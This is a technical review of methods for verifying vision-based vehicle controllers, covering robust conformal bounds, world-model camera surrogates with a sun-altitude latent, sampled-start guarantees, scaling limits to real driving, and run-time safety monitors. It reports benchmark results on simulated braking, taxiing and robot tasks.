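Collecting runs in mixed conditions helps only if the mixture stays the same, and even then the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 4 per cent of runs take place at night, every one of them could leave the tube without breaking a 95 per cent guarantee.

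Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited difference between the distributions of calibration and deployment data. Hashemi and colleagues calibrate on simulated runs and assume that the distribution of real runs is within a chosen distance τ of the simulated one. Their method works with several distance measures, and their experiments use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

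The correction is simple for this distance. If the score is below some value c with a probability of 98 per cent in simulation, and τ is 0.03, then the real probability is at least 95 per cent. In general,

P(real score ≤ c) ≥ P(simulated score ≤ c) − τ

To guarantee 95 per cent on the real system, researchers therefore have to calibrate at 98 per cent. With 999 runs, they use roughly the 980th smallest score instead of the 950th. The minimum number of runs rises from 19 to about 50. If τ is 0.05 or more, no finite bound can give a 95 per cent guarantee, because the change in conditions could use up the entire 5 per cent allowance.

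Hashemi and colleagues tested the correction by adding more noise to their systems than during calibration. The last two columns show how many of 300,000 new runs had scores within the bound.

| System | Assumed maximum shift | Estimated shift | Target | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 0.24 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
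| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 0.21 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The correction worked in all three tests, and without it coverage fell below the target. The quadcopter's inflated tubes still contained all 10,000 test runs without the correction, apparently because they were loose enough to compensate, but the oscillator's tighter tube contained only 56.5 per cent of test runs.

Allowing for a shift lowers the coverage that can be guaranteed. To guarantee 77 per cent coverage for the oscillator after the shift, Hashemi and colleagues had to compute a tube with 99.5 per cent coverage before the shift. A 95 per cent guarantee would have been impossible in any of the three tests. Raising the standard deviation of the noise by only 38 per cent produced the oscillator's estimated shift of 0.21, and changing from a simulator to a physical camera could easily cause a larger one.

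Choosing τ is the other difficulty. Hashemi and colleagues estimated the shift from 300,000 runs, which they could do because their "real" systems were also simulations. An engineer with 300,000 runs of a physical vehicle could calibrate on those directly and wouldn't need the correction. With only a few real runs, τ is mostly an assumption, and the guarantee fails if the true shift is larger than τ.

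Only changes in the score matter, though. Repainting the car ahead could alter every image without changing any braking command, and the scores would then stay the same. Hashemi and colleagues use a general result that the shift in the scores can't exceed the shift in the trajectories. A small τ may therefore be reasonable even when the images look very different, but checking this requires running the controller under the new conditions.

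### The narrower claim in the revised paper

Geng and colleagues claim less in the revised paper, which introduces action-guided splitting, than in the December 2025 version. They say that their certificates hold only for the surrogate loop, and they leave the transfer to the real system for future work. For that transfer, they suggest bounding the deviation between the two loops statistically, as they did in the December version. In their discussion of limitations, they don't explain why they made the change.

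The revised paper instead measures how closely the DWM matches the true images and behaviour. The DWM's mean squared image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the cGAN's, its error in the controller's action 1.6 to 16.9 times lower, and its trajectory discrepancy 1.2 to 50 times lower. These figures compare two models on sampled data and don't bound the error of a new run.

The earlier theorem still holds, because its proof works for any sound tube, but the change means that the results of action-guided splitting apply only to the surrogate. Transferring them to the real camera would require a new bound for the loops in the revised paper, and inflating the tubes could leave many of the resolved cells unresolved again. For the four-variable braking task, the calibration runs would also have to cover different brake strengths.

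## 2026: modelling lighting and weather as bounded physical inputs

Calibration runs can include different lighting, but the conformal guarantee then holds only on average over the sampled conditions. Proving a property for every lighting condition in a stated range requires a camera model that takes lighting as an input.

The DWM has no input for lighting or weather. If its training images show the road at noon, the verifier does not compute how the controller would respond to the same car at dusk, so the proof covers only noon. Akinwande and colleagues raised this objection in September 2026. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* also lists large lighting variations among its limitations.

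Akinwande and colleagues trained a single model whose latent variable is a physical quantity, so the verifier can bound the controller's actions over an interval of conditions. Separate deterministic models for noon and dusk would not cover the light levels in between, where a controller that works at both times could still fail.

### Geometry from the state, appearance from the light

The model is a decoder much like the DWM. For the colour version of the emergency braking benchmark, a fully connected layer turns the state into 32 small grids of numbers, called channels. Three transposed convolutions enlarge the grids to 32 by 32 and reduce their number to 8. A final convolution combines these into a colour image.

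The latent z enters through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which rescales and shifts each channel:

FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

Here h is the grid of numbers in one channel, and γ(z) and β(z) are affine functions of z with separate weights for each channel. Suppose h is 1 at one point of the grid and 2 at another, and the current light gives γ = −0.5 and β = 0.1. The two values become 0.6 and 1.1, which halves the contrast between the points without moving the pattern. The latent therefore changes how things look in the image but not where they appear, which the state determines.

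The decoder applies FiLM once to the last 8 channels and once to the three colour channels of the image. All FiLM weights start at zero, which makes γ and β zero and leaves h unchanged. The decoder therefore starts as a function of the state alone and learns the effect of the light during training.

In the braking model, z is the sun's altitude, between 0 and 90 degrees. Akinwande and colleagues include weather in their definition of the real environment, but the model has no input for rain, fog or a wet road.

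With one latent and 11 modulated channels, FiLM accounts for only 44 of the model's 28,591 trained parameters. At a given state, each pixel is a quadratic function of the sun's altitude before a final function limits it to the allowed range. This suits a scene that darkens gradually. A shadow edge that sweeps across the road is harder to reproduce, because each pixel would have to change abruptly at a different altitude. A different car ahead would also be difficult, because it changes the shapes in the image, which the design ties to the state.

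The data came from 240 braking runs in one town of the CARLA simulator and contained 13,056 frames. The sun altitude was chosen at random for each run and stayed fixed during it. The controller acted on the true state, and the simulator recorded that state and the sun altitude with every frame. Akinwande and colleagues used 150 runs for training, 40 for validation and 50 for testing, so no test frame came from a run used for training.

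The training loss adds the average absolute pixel error to a term that rewards structural similarity. Unlike the DWM's loss, it doesn't involve the controller, so engineers can use the same model with different controllers. However, training doesn't push the controller's action on a generated image towards its action on the corresponding real image.

### Bounding a product of two uncertain numbers

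Standard verification tools can bound every operation in this model except the product γ(z)·h. The light determines the first factor and the state determines the second, so both are uncertain during a proof. Akinwande and colleagues bound the product with the McCormick relaxation, a method from optimisation.

Suppose that γ lies between γ₁ and γ₂, and h between h₁ and h₂. Neither γ − γ₁ nor h − h₁ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out gives

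γ·h ≥ γ₁·h + h₁·γ − γ₁·h₁

The same argument with the other limits gives three more bounds:

γ·h ≥ γ₂·h + h₂·γ − γ₂·h₂

γ·h ≤ γ₂·h + h₁·γ − γ₂·h₁

γ·h ≤ γ₁·h + h₂·γ − γ₁·h₂

Each right-hand side is linear in γ and h, so the verifier can use these bounds just as it uses the linear bounds on a ReLU.

For example, let γ lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and h between 1 and 2. The true range of (1 + γ)·h is 0.8 to 2.4. Plain intervals bound h and γ·h separately and add the results, which gives 0.6 to 2.4. The first McCormick bound gives h + γ·h ≥ 0.8·h + γ + 0.2. The right side is at least 0.8, so adding this bound makes the computed range exact.

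The bounds are still loose in the middle. At γ = 0 and h = 1.5 the product is zero, but the four inequalities allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The largest error is always a quarter of the product of the widths of γ's and h's ranges. The verification procedure splits only the gap and the speed, so the sun's altitude keeps its full range, but splitting a cell of states still reduces the error because it narrows the range of h.

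The model uses batch normalisation on its channels for a similar reason. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed multipliers, so it is affine and adds no error. Layer normalisation, a common alternative, divides by a quantity calculated from the input, and verifiers bound that division loosely.

### How closely the images match

Akinwande and colleagues compared the generated images with held-out frames from the taxiing and braking benchmarks. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) of the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

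| Benchmark | Camera model | Parameters | RMSE | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | cGAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
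| Braking, colour | Self-attention GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is the most convincing. Even the smallest world model beat the distilled GAN with about a fifth as many parameters, although the GAN learned from a network trained on all 10,000 frames, including the test frames.

On the greyscale braking task, the difference in structural similarity is much larger than the difference in RMSE. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the GANs reproduce the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. As noted earlier, the braking GANs may also have trained on different scenes.

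These results don't show much about the value of physical latents. Only the colour braking model has one, so the improvements on the other two benchmarks must come from something else, probably training directly on the images. In the colour comparison, the world model received the true sun altitude of each frame, while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range. Because sun altitude indicates how bright the scene is, the world model should match each frame better than the GAN.

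The measurements also don't test coverage as Katz and colleagues' recall metric does, because nobody searched the range of sun altitudes for the generated image closest to each real frame. Even with the correct altitude, an RMSE of 0.1181 over the 3,072 values in a colour image corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 6.5, where a distance of 1 means one value changing from its minimum to its maximum. The proof adds no margin around the generated images to allow for this error, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera.

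### Verifying the colour benchmark

Cai and colleagues had reported no results for the colour benchmark at 20 Hz. Its GAN has 3.86 million parameters, and Akinwande and colleagues found that the verification problem didn't fit in the memory of an H100 GPU. With their own world model in its place, the combined procedure that had settled the greyscale benchmark produced these results in 550 GPU-hours:

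| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| Verified | 4,677 |
| Falsified | 3,498 |
| Unresolved, not yet analysed | 1,822 |
| Unresolved after analysis | 3 |

The procedure therefore settled almost 82 per cent of the grid. Most of the remaining cells are unresolved because the analysis was unfinished. Many of them may be safe, since sampling found nearly the same number of unsafe cells as on the greyscale version and so had probably already covered the whole grid. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, if the last fifth of the grid is as slow as it was on the greyscale version.

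But 82 per cent overstates how much the proofs establish about the controller. The equations of motion are unchanged, so the car still stops without braking in 3,776 cells and can't avoid a collision from about 3,300 others. The controller affects the outcome only in the remaining 2,900 or so. If the procedure settled all the other cells, more than 60 per cent of these 2,900 are unresolved. The proofs cover about 900 of them, compared with about 2,760 on the greyscale version.

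### The cost of an attention-based perception head

Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's perception head, the part of the controller that estimates the gap from the image, with a convolutional one, and the 4,677 verified cells are for this replacement. The head in the released colour version uses attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of an image by multiplying quantities that both depend on the image. A verifier therefore has to bound many more products of uncertain numbers than FiLM creates, and Akinwande and colleagues describe efficient bounds for attention as an open problem.

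To measure the difference, they ran three heads on the same world model for about 10 GPU-hours each. Each run started with a block of 100 cells with gaps from 10.8 to 16.8 metres and speeds from 8.7 to 11.7 m/s. In nearly all of this block, the car hits the obstacle unless the controller brakes. Runs that finished the block continued with other unresolved cells.

| Perception head | Parameters | Cells verified | GPU time per verified cell | Average error in the gap |
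|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.384 m |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.166 m |

The convolutional and small attention heads have similar sizes and almost identical accuracy, so attention seems to have roughly doubled the verification time. (The times are approximate because up to three processes shared a GPU.) The full-sized attention head estimated the gap more than twice as accurately as the others, but verifying it took about 12 times as long per cell as verifying the convolutional head. A designer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate controller.

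### A sun that can jump at every step

The sun's altitude stays constant within each training run, but the proof lets it take any value from 0 to 90 degrees at every step. This difference doesn't affect the decoder, which generates each frame separately, but it means the reachable sets include runs in which the sun jumps from one step to the next. In reality, the sun's altitude changes by at most about 0.05 degrees during an 11.9-second run.

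As with random latents, this freedom adds width only if different altitudes are the most dangerous at different points in a run. Suppose that the controller brakes weakly in low sun at high speeds and weakly in high sun at low speeds. With the benchmark's equations of motion, a car that starts at 20 m/s then stops in these distances:

| Sun | Brake command above 10 m/s | Brake command below 10 m/s | Stopping distance |
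|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 0.7 | 0.3 | 35.8 m |
| Always low | 0.3 | 0.7 | 44.1 m |
| High, then low | 0.7 | 0.7 | 31.7 m |
| Low, then high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 48.2 m |

The stopping distances differ by 8.3 metres if the sun stays at one of these two altitudes, and by 16.5 metres if it can switch between them. A car that starts 46 metres from the obstacle stops in time if the sun stays at either altitude, but the verifier can't prove the car safe because switching leads to a crash.

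A falsified cell can be misleading for the same reason, since a crash in the surrogate may depend on a sequence of light changes that never occurs. Verified cells aren't affected, because the proof covers every constant altitude.

Treating the sun's altitude as a third state variable that never changes would remove the impossible runs. Dividing it into nine bands of 10 degrees would produce 90,000 cells instead of 10,000, although each might be easier to settle. Engineers would also get more useful verdicts, such as "safe from this cell if the sun is above 20 degrees", which are possible only because the latent has a physical meaning.

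### Sampling the starting states

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, kept a cGAN with random latents and gave up covering every starting state. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw N starting states independently from the distribution D that the vehicle will face in use.
2. For each one, compute the states that the surrogate can reach within K steps, allowing any latent value at every step.
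3. Count the number V of starting states whose reachable sets are entirely safe.

The share of all starting states that are safe is then at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

with confidence 1 − δ. This is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, whatever the distribution. With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is 0.030. If the verifier proves 1,900 of the 2,000 states safe, then at least 92 per cent of starting states are safe, and the procedure that produced this figure gives a correct bound at least 95 per cent of the time.

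For each sampled starting state, the proof covers every latent value and every sequence of latent values. For the rest of the starting range, the method only bounds the share of states that are safe. It does not prove that any particular new starting state is safe, or identify which states belong to the remaining 8 per cent.

Sampling helps because the number of samples, N, doesn't depend on the number of state variables, whereas the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with it. With 2,000 samples, the margin is 3 percentage points for any number of variables. Each computation also starts from a single point, so the first reachable set has no width.

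Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to guaranteeing very high safety levels. Even if all 2,000 states pass, it guarantees only 97 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent would take at least 1.8 million passing states. If all 2,000 pass, an exact calculation would guarantee about 99.85 per cent.

### From generated images to real ones

Ma and colleagues connect the proof to the real camera by assuming that, for every state and every real environment, some latent value produces an image within a distance ε of the real one. Their theorem requires the verifier to check every image within ε of a generated image. Under the assumption, these include every real image, so the real reachable set lies inside the computed one. Katz and colleagues had suggested a similar margin of noise but left it for future work.

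The argument is sound if the assumption holds, but the assumption concerns the worst image in any environment, so checking a finite set of images can disprove it but not prove it. A larger ε makes the assumption more plausible and widens the reachable sets. Conformal prediction needs no such assumption, but it needs real runs from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

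Ma and colleagues train the controller to be verifiable, whereas most of the work described so far analyses an existing controller. In the lane-following tasks, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the vehicle's offset over K steps. The training loss is the sum of the bounds' absolute values divided by K − 1. If the bounds are −0.2 and 0.4 metres and K is 11, the loss is 0.06. Training can reduce the loss by making the controller steer closer to the centre or by changing the network so that its bounds are tighter.

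A second term in the loss preserves the original controller's performance. Without it, training could produce a network that is easy to bound but drives badly. The method also stores starting states that are hard to prove safe and samples them more often. The horizon starts short and grows during training.

The researchers tested the method on simulated aircraft taxiing, lane following in the CARLA simulator, a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city, and a simulated drone avoiding obstacles. The 2025 version of *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, which covers the first three, gives more detail about the camera models. Each model produces 8-by-16 greyscale images and has ten latents between −1 and 1. The researchers trained the taxiing and CARLA models on 20,000 labelled images each. For the miniature city, they labelled 400 images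 by hand and used them to adjust the CARLA model.

In all three tasks, the trained controllers had higher guaranteed safety than controllers from three existing methods, based on 2,000 starting states. In simulated runs from 100 random starting states, they kept to the centre of the lane about as well as the other controllers. Part of the improvement in guaranteed safety may be due to the choice of test, because Ma and colleagues trained their controllers to reduce the same kind of bounds that the verifier computed.

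Ma and colleagues' generator has more latents than the GANs in the other studies, but at the expense of image size. They describe the proof as covering all possible latent values. They list low resolution, greyscale images and the still small number of latents as limitations.

### Removing, bounding or sampling the variation

| | Deterministic model | Physical latent | Learned latents, sampled starts |
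|---|---|---|---|
| Images considered at each state | One | One for each sun altitude | Every image the generator can produce |
| Starting states covered | All those in verified cells | All those in verified cells | A guaranteed share |
| Link to the real camera | Conformal bound, in one version of the work | Measured image error | Assumed distance ε |

The three approaches handle rain differently. A deterministic model trained in dry weather leaves it out. The model with a physical latent also leaves it out, but its list of inputs makes the omission obvious, and an engineer can restrict the vehicle to dry weather or train a model with rainfall as a second latent. A generator trained on some rainy images might cover rain in its latent range, but nobody can tell from the latents how heavy that rain is or whether the proof covers a downpour.

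The simulator has to vary each added physical input during data collection, and the training runs have to cover combinations of these inputs. Each new input also widens the set of images that the verifier must consider at every step. Akinwande and colleagues have so far tested only one such input.

Ma and colleagues require safety for every latent value instead of sampling the lighting, because they argue that the range of visual conditions is much harder to describe or sample than the range of starting states. Conformal calibration, by contrast, samples the lighting together with the starting state. If researchers sampled the starting state and all the latent values for every step, each run would be fully determined. An ordinary simulation could then determine whether each sample is safe, and Hoeffding's inequality would apply to the results without any reachability analysis.

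## How far the methods reach towards real driving

The most complete proofs so far concern a simulated car braking for one stationary obstacle. The table compares two versions of that task with ordinary driving. Details of the AEBS benchmark come from Akinwande and colleagues, and details of the four-variable task come from *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*.

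| | AEBS, colour version | Four-variable braking task | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Gap and speed | Gap, speed, brake strength, constant deceleration | Motion of the car and of everything near it |
| Camera image | 32 by 32, colour | 96 by 96, greyscale | Usually several cameras, each with far more pixels |
| Other road users | One stationary obstacle | One stopped vehicle | Many, most of them able to move |
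| Equations of motion | Exact | Exact, with two uncertain constants | Approximate |
| Controller's input | Current image and true speed | Current image | Often past images as well |
| Time covered | 11.9 seconds | 2 seconds | A whole journey |

These differences compound each other. Adding a pedestrian, for example, adds state variables and also requires an image sharp enough to show the pedestrian.

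### Small images and small networks

A colour AEBS frame contains 3,072 values, while a one-megapixel colour camera produces 3 million, about a thousand times as many. Shrinking the image before the controller processes it would make verification easier but would also remove small objects. With a 90-degree field of view, an object w metres wide at a distance of D metres appears about (W/2)·(w/D) pixels wide in an image W pixels wide. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 60 metres away is therefore about an eighth of a pixel wide if W is 32, and eight pixels wide if W is 1,920.

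The networks are small too. The controller in the four-variable braking task has about 37,000 parameters. The colour AEBS controller with the convolutional perception head has about 220,000, judging by its layer sizes. A network with a billion parameters, which is modest for a current vision-language model, would be about 4,500 times as large as the colour AEBS controller.

The parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, because how loose the bounds are depends on how many units have a bend within their input range. Even at the present scale, tighter bounds take much longer to compute. On ten starting boxes of the braking task, Geng and colleagues narrowed the average range of the safety margin from 0.62 to 0.23 by using CROWN instead of their default linear relaxation, but the average time per box rose from 1.9 to 98 seconds.

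### Each new variable multiplies the cells

Dividing each of n state variables into N parts produces N^n cells. With N = 100, the two variables of AEBS give 10,000 cells, and four variables would give 100 million. The greyscale benchmark took about a tenth of a GPU-hour per cell on average. At that rate, 100 million cells would take about 10 million GPU-hours, or roughly 1,200 years on one GPU.

Four variables are enough to describe a single car moving on a flat surface: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Adding three more cars brings the total to 16 variables and the grid to 10^32 cells. Dividing each range in half instead would give only 65,536 cells, but each cell would span half the range of every variable, which is far too coarse for a useful bound.

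Adaptive splitting avoids building the whole grid. The action-guided method of Geng and colleagues produced these results within a fixed computing time:

| Task | State variables | Time limit | Boxes analysed | Share unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 400 s | 2,780 | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 6,627 | 4.3% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 800 s | 11,830 | 8.2% |
| Braking | 4 | 800 s | 13,335 | 55.6% |

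The tasks differ in more than their number of variables, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. In the four-variable tasks, cells could be split only down to 1/64 of the range in each direction, instead of 1/256. A full grid of cells that size would have 16.8 million cells, more than a thousand times as many as the method analysed.

The choice of which variable to split matters more as the number of variables grows. On the cart and pole, gradient-based splitting left 86 per cent unresolved, compared with 8 per cent for the action-guided rule. The gradient-based method never split the cart's velocity, which a single image doesn't show, while the action-guided rule chose velocity for 34 per cent of its splits.

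In traffic, splitting works well only if most variables are irrelevant most of the time. If a controller reads the state directly, its verifier can often ignore a car that is too far away to collide. A vision-based controller may still detect that car and brake for it, or fail to detect a nearer one. Its verifier can therefore ignore the distant car only after showing that the car's appearance in the image doesn't change the controller's action.

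### Road users that move

A moving obstacle, unlike a stationary one, can act in different ways, so the verifier needs a set of the obstacle's possible actions at every step, just as it needs a range of values for a latent variable.

Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After two seconds, it could be anywhere from 24 to 46 metres beyond its starting point. After four seconds, it could have stopped at 25 metres or reached 104. This 79-metre range comes from uncertainty about what the driver ahead will do, so a tighter network bound can't reduce it. Assuming that the driver never brakes hard would reduce it, but the proof would then not cover hard braking by the car ahead, which is the event that emergency braking is meant to handle.

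The camera model would also have to generate images of other road users. The model with a physical latent can vary brightness and contrast, but the shapes in its images depend only on the gap. Each additional vehicle would need inputs for its position and heading, and probably for its size and type. Vehicles can also hide other road users, so a small change in position can suddenly reveal a pedestrian. This abrupt change in the image makes the controller's response harder to bound, and a grid of training images may miss it.

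### Controllers that remember

The loop in the first section assumes that the controller's action depends only on the current image, but many driving tasks need more than that. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) point out in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* that a sequence of past images contains information about speed and direction of motion. The AEBS controller doesn't need a sequence because it receives the car's true speed as a separate input and the obstacle doesn't move.

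If a controller reads the current and previous images, its action is

u(t) = C(P(s(t)), P(s(t−1)))

The state in the analysis must then include both s(t) and s(t−1), so two variables become four, or 20 with ten images. A recurrent network instead keeps an internal memory, h, which it updates after each image. The state becomes the pair (s, h), and h may contain hundreds of numbers.

A verifier may not need to split all these numbers. If every run starts with an empty memory, h has a single known value at the start. But the analysis must then track how memory and physical state are related as the run continues. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at exactly 6 m/s and takes an image every tenth of a second. The previous gap was between 7.5 and 7.7 metres, and the current gap is between 6.9 and 7.1. The gap always shrinks by 0.6 metres between images, but treating the two intervals as independent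 allows any change from 0.4 to 0.8 metres. The verifier must therefore include the controller's response to every apparent approach speed from 4 to 8 m/s.

An analysis that starts with an empty memory also covers only the beginning of a drive. To prove that a car brakes safely after ten minutes in traffic, the verifier would need a set containing every memory the controller could have built up by then.

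### Uncertain brakes and long journeys

Akinwande and colleagues include a term for disturbances to the motion in their formal model, but they set it to zero for both the aircraft and the car. Their proofs therefore don't allow for a slope, a worn tyre or a delay in the brakes.

Small errors can change many verdicts. At full braking on AEBS, a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in about 25.2 metres. If the deceleration is 10 per cent lower, it needs 28.0 metres, a difference of almost five cells. A delay of a tenth of a second adds another 2 metres. Each source of error needs its own bound, from physical limits or measurements, and each bound widens the reachable sets.

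The four-variable braking task includes some of this uncertainty by making brake strength a constant but unknown state variable. On a real road, friction can also change during a stop, for example when the car crosses a patch of ice. The analysis would have to let brake strength vary from step to step, which would add the same extra width as letting a latent change at every step.

The time horizon is a separate difficulty. Emergency braking ends when the car stops, but lane keeping has no fixed end. A 20-minute journey at 20 Hz has 24,000 steps, about 100 times as many as the AEBS analysis, and a tube computed over that many steps would accumulate too much error. The usual alternative is to find a set of states that the vehicle never leaves, as Katz and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. But this requires analysing the controller over the whole set, which is hard when there are many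 state variables.

### Why convincing video is not enough

Generative driving simulators predict future video of complicated scenes from past frames and the car's actions. Their output can look much more realistic than the images in these benchmarks, but this realism doesn't make the simulators easier to verify.

Unlike the camera models in the verification loop, a video generator learns movement as well as appearance. Because it outputs a sequence of images, checking the gap requires a second network, and the proof then depends on that network's errors too.

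Many video generators also start from random noise and run a large network repeatedly to turn it into an image. A sound analysis would have to cover every noise value in a chosen range, through every repetition, for every frame. This is the same problem as covering the cGAN's latent inputs, but with thousands of random inputs instead of two or four.

A world model can also predict impossible events in plausible images. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy describe a simulated car whose world model had no training examples of it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the image. Each frame looked normal, but a safety analysis based on the prediction would have missed the failure.

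*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, separates the quality of a generated video from whether it ends in the same success or failure as the real run would. Some evaluation methods still rely on people to judge the generated runs. Human judgement can support a useful test, but it doesn't give a bound on every possible run.

Generative simulators are better suited to finding failures, because engineers can check a suspected crash in another simulator or on a test track. Akinwande and colleagues cite earlier work in which failures found in world models also occurred in real systems. A large generator could also supply training images for a camera model small enough for a verifier to handle. The proof would then apply only to the small model, and would not account for anything that model failed to learn from the large one.

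### Where the analysis is already useful

Emergency braking is a good candidate for verification because it is a narrow function with a clear property to prove. It can operate separately from the system that chooses the route or changes lanes, so the proof doesn't have to cover everything the car does. An engineer can also limit it to certain speeds and weather conditions. Gaps in the camera model and equations of motion still matter, but they are easier to list and test for one function than for a complete driving system.

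Even an incomplete analysis can show where a controller needs work. In about 3,300 of the 3,464 greyscale AEBS cells with crashes, even full braking can't always prevent a collision. A better controller could probably avoid the crashes in the other 160 or so, so engineers should examine those cells first. They can rerun the crashes with simulator images to find out whether the controller or the camera model caused them, then add the difficult images to the training data.

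Engineers can also use the same grid to compare controllers, as long as the camera model, verifier and computing time are the same for each. A safer controller can still have a smaller verified region if it is slower to verify, and the most accurate perception head in the previous section was also the slowest. For a fair comparison, engineers therefore have to report crashes and unresolved cells separately.

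### Checking the plan instead of the network

Another approach leaves the driving network unverified and checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Wan and colleagues describe a method called fail-safe motion planning, which works even in dense urban traffic:

1. A planner proposes a trajectory.
2. An optimiser looks for a second trajectory that branches off from it and brings the car to a state where it can remain safe.
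3. The car follows the proposed trajectory only if the optimiser finds such an escape.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, checks a new plan every half-second and can brake at 6 m/s². It moves 5 metres before the next check and needs another 8.3 metres to stop. The method has to establish that about 13.3 metres of road will stay clear, but it doesn't need to predict the whole journey. If the next check fails, the car uses the escape manoeuvre it has already verified.

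Checking the proposed path, rather than the network that produced it, largely avoids the problems of network size and controller memory. Short plans that end in a safe state also deal with the problem of long time horizons. However, the checker needs data on where other road users are and how they might move. If the camera system misses a pedestrian, the checker may approve a path that hits them.

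A separate perception system therefore still needs a bound on its errors. Wan and colleagues describe a method that computes reachable sets with such a bound for a vehicle that estimates its state from images. The bound holds with high probability, but only in a trusted region close to the training data. They also argue that a formal check is credible only if its state estimates and assumptions about motion fit the real task.

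The method also requires a driving system that outputs a trajectory. A controller that maps pixels directly to a brake command gives the checker only one action at a time. Engineers can still check whether an escape maneuver exists after that action, but they can't check the controller's longer-term plan because it doesn't output one.

### Predicting danger from recent images

As the vehicle drives, a run-time monitor estimates whether it is heading towards an unsafe state. It doesn't have to cover every starting state in advance, and it can use the actual images from the current journey.

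Mao and colleagues built monitors for a simulated racing car, a cart and pole, and a small physical Donkey Car. The monitors don't need the equations of motion or the true state while they run. They use world models, which predict the future, unlike the camera models in the earlier sections. One network compresses recent images into short codes, a second predicts the codes some steps ahead, and a third classifies the predicted situation as safe or unsafe. For comparison, they also trained networks to predict safety directly from recent images.

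On the racing car, where "safe" means being on the track, the best monitor became much less reliable as it looked further ahead:

| Steps ahead | F1 score | Unsafe situations called safe |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94.6% | 18% |
| 120 | 89.4% | 27% |
| 180 | 79.0% | 36% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that predicting the future first works better than predicting the verdict directly, especially over long horizons. Their results support this only for some designs. At 180 steps on the racing car, the best world-model monitor scored 79 per cent, but the other three scored between 62 and 74 per cent, below all four direct networks. On the physical car, a simple direct network matched the best world-model monitor at the two longer horizons.

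The monitors can also output a probability of safety. To calibrate it, Mao and colleagues sorted held-out examples into groups with similar predicted probabilities and compared each group's average prediction with the share that turned out safe. They then used conformal prediction to bound the difference. On the racing car, the average bound was 0.092, so a prediction of 0.90 would become a range of about 0.81 to 0.99. The bounds held for 96.2 per cent of the test groups on average, against a target of 95 per cent.

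Like the earlier conformal guarantees, this one applies only on average. A predicted safety probability of 0.90 can be correct for a group as a whole even if only 60 per cent of its night-time examples are safe. The calibration examples also come from independent runs, but a monitor on a real journey makes many related predictions from overlapping images.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Predicted images can be blurred or distorted, which makes them hard to classify as safe or unsafe. On a set of badly distorted racing-car predictions, the image-based safety judge classified 53 per cent of unsafe situations as safe, compared with 0.4 per cent on normal images. Mao and colleagues reduced the error on the distorted set to 7 per cent by adapting the judge as it ran. They made several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusted the network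 so that its outputs were consistent and confident across all the copies.

This deals with distortion from the monitor's own predictions, not with new roads or unexpected weather. Mao and colleagues rely on the probability range becoming wider on unfamiliar journeys, but their procedure fixes the width for each group in advance. If the network is wrongly confident about an unfamiliar image, the monitor will use the width for confident predictions.

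Seo and colleagues measure unfamiliarity directly. They train several networks on the same data to predict the next compressed state. The networks tend to disagree where the data are scarce, and a conformal threshold determines how much disagreement counts as unfamiliar. Their safety filter replaces the robot's action if it is likely to lead to failure or to an unfamiliar state.

They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting conditions, the results were:

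| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter for predicted failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter that also avoids unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The full filter halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed, and the filter replaced about 38 per cent of the robot's actions. A variant with a different measure of uncertainty had a slightly lower failure rate of 18 per cent, but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished.

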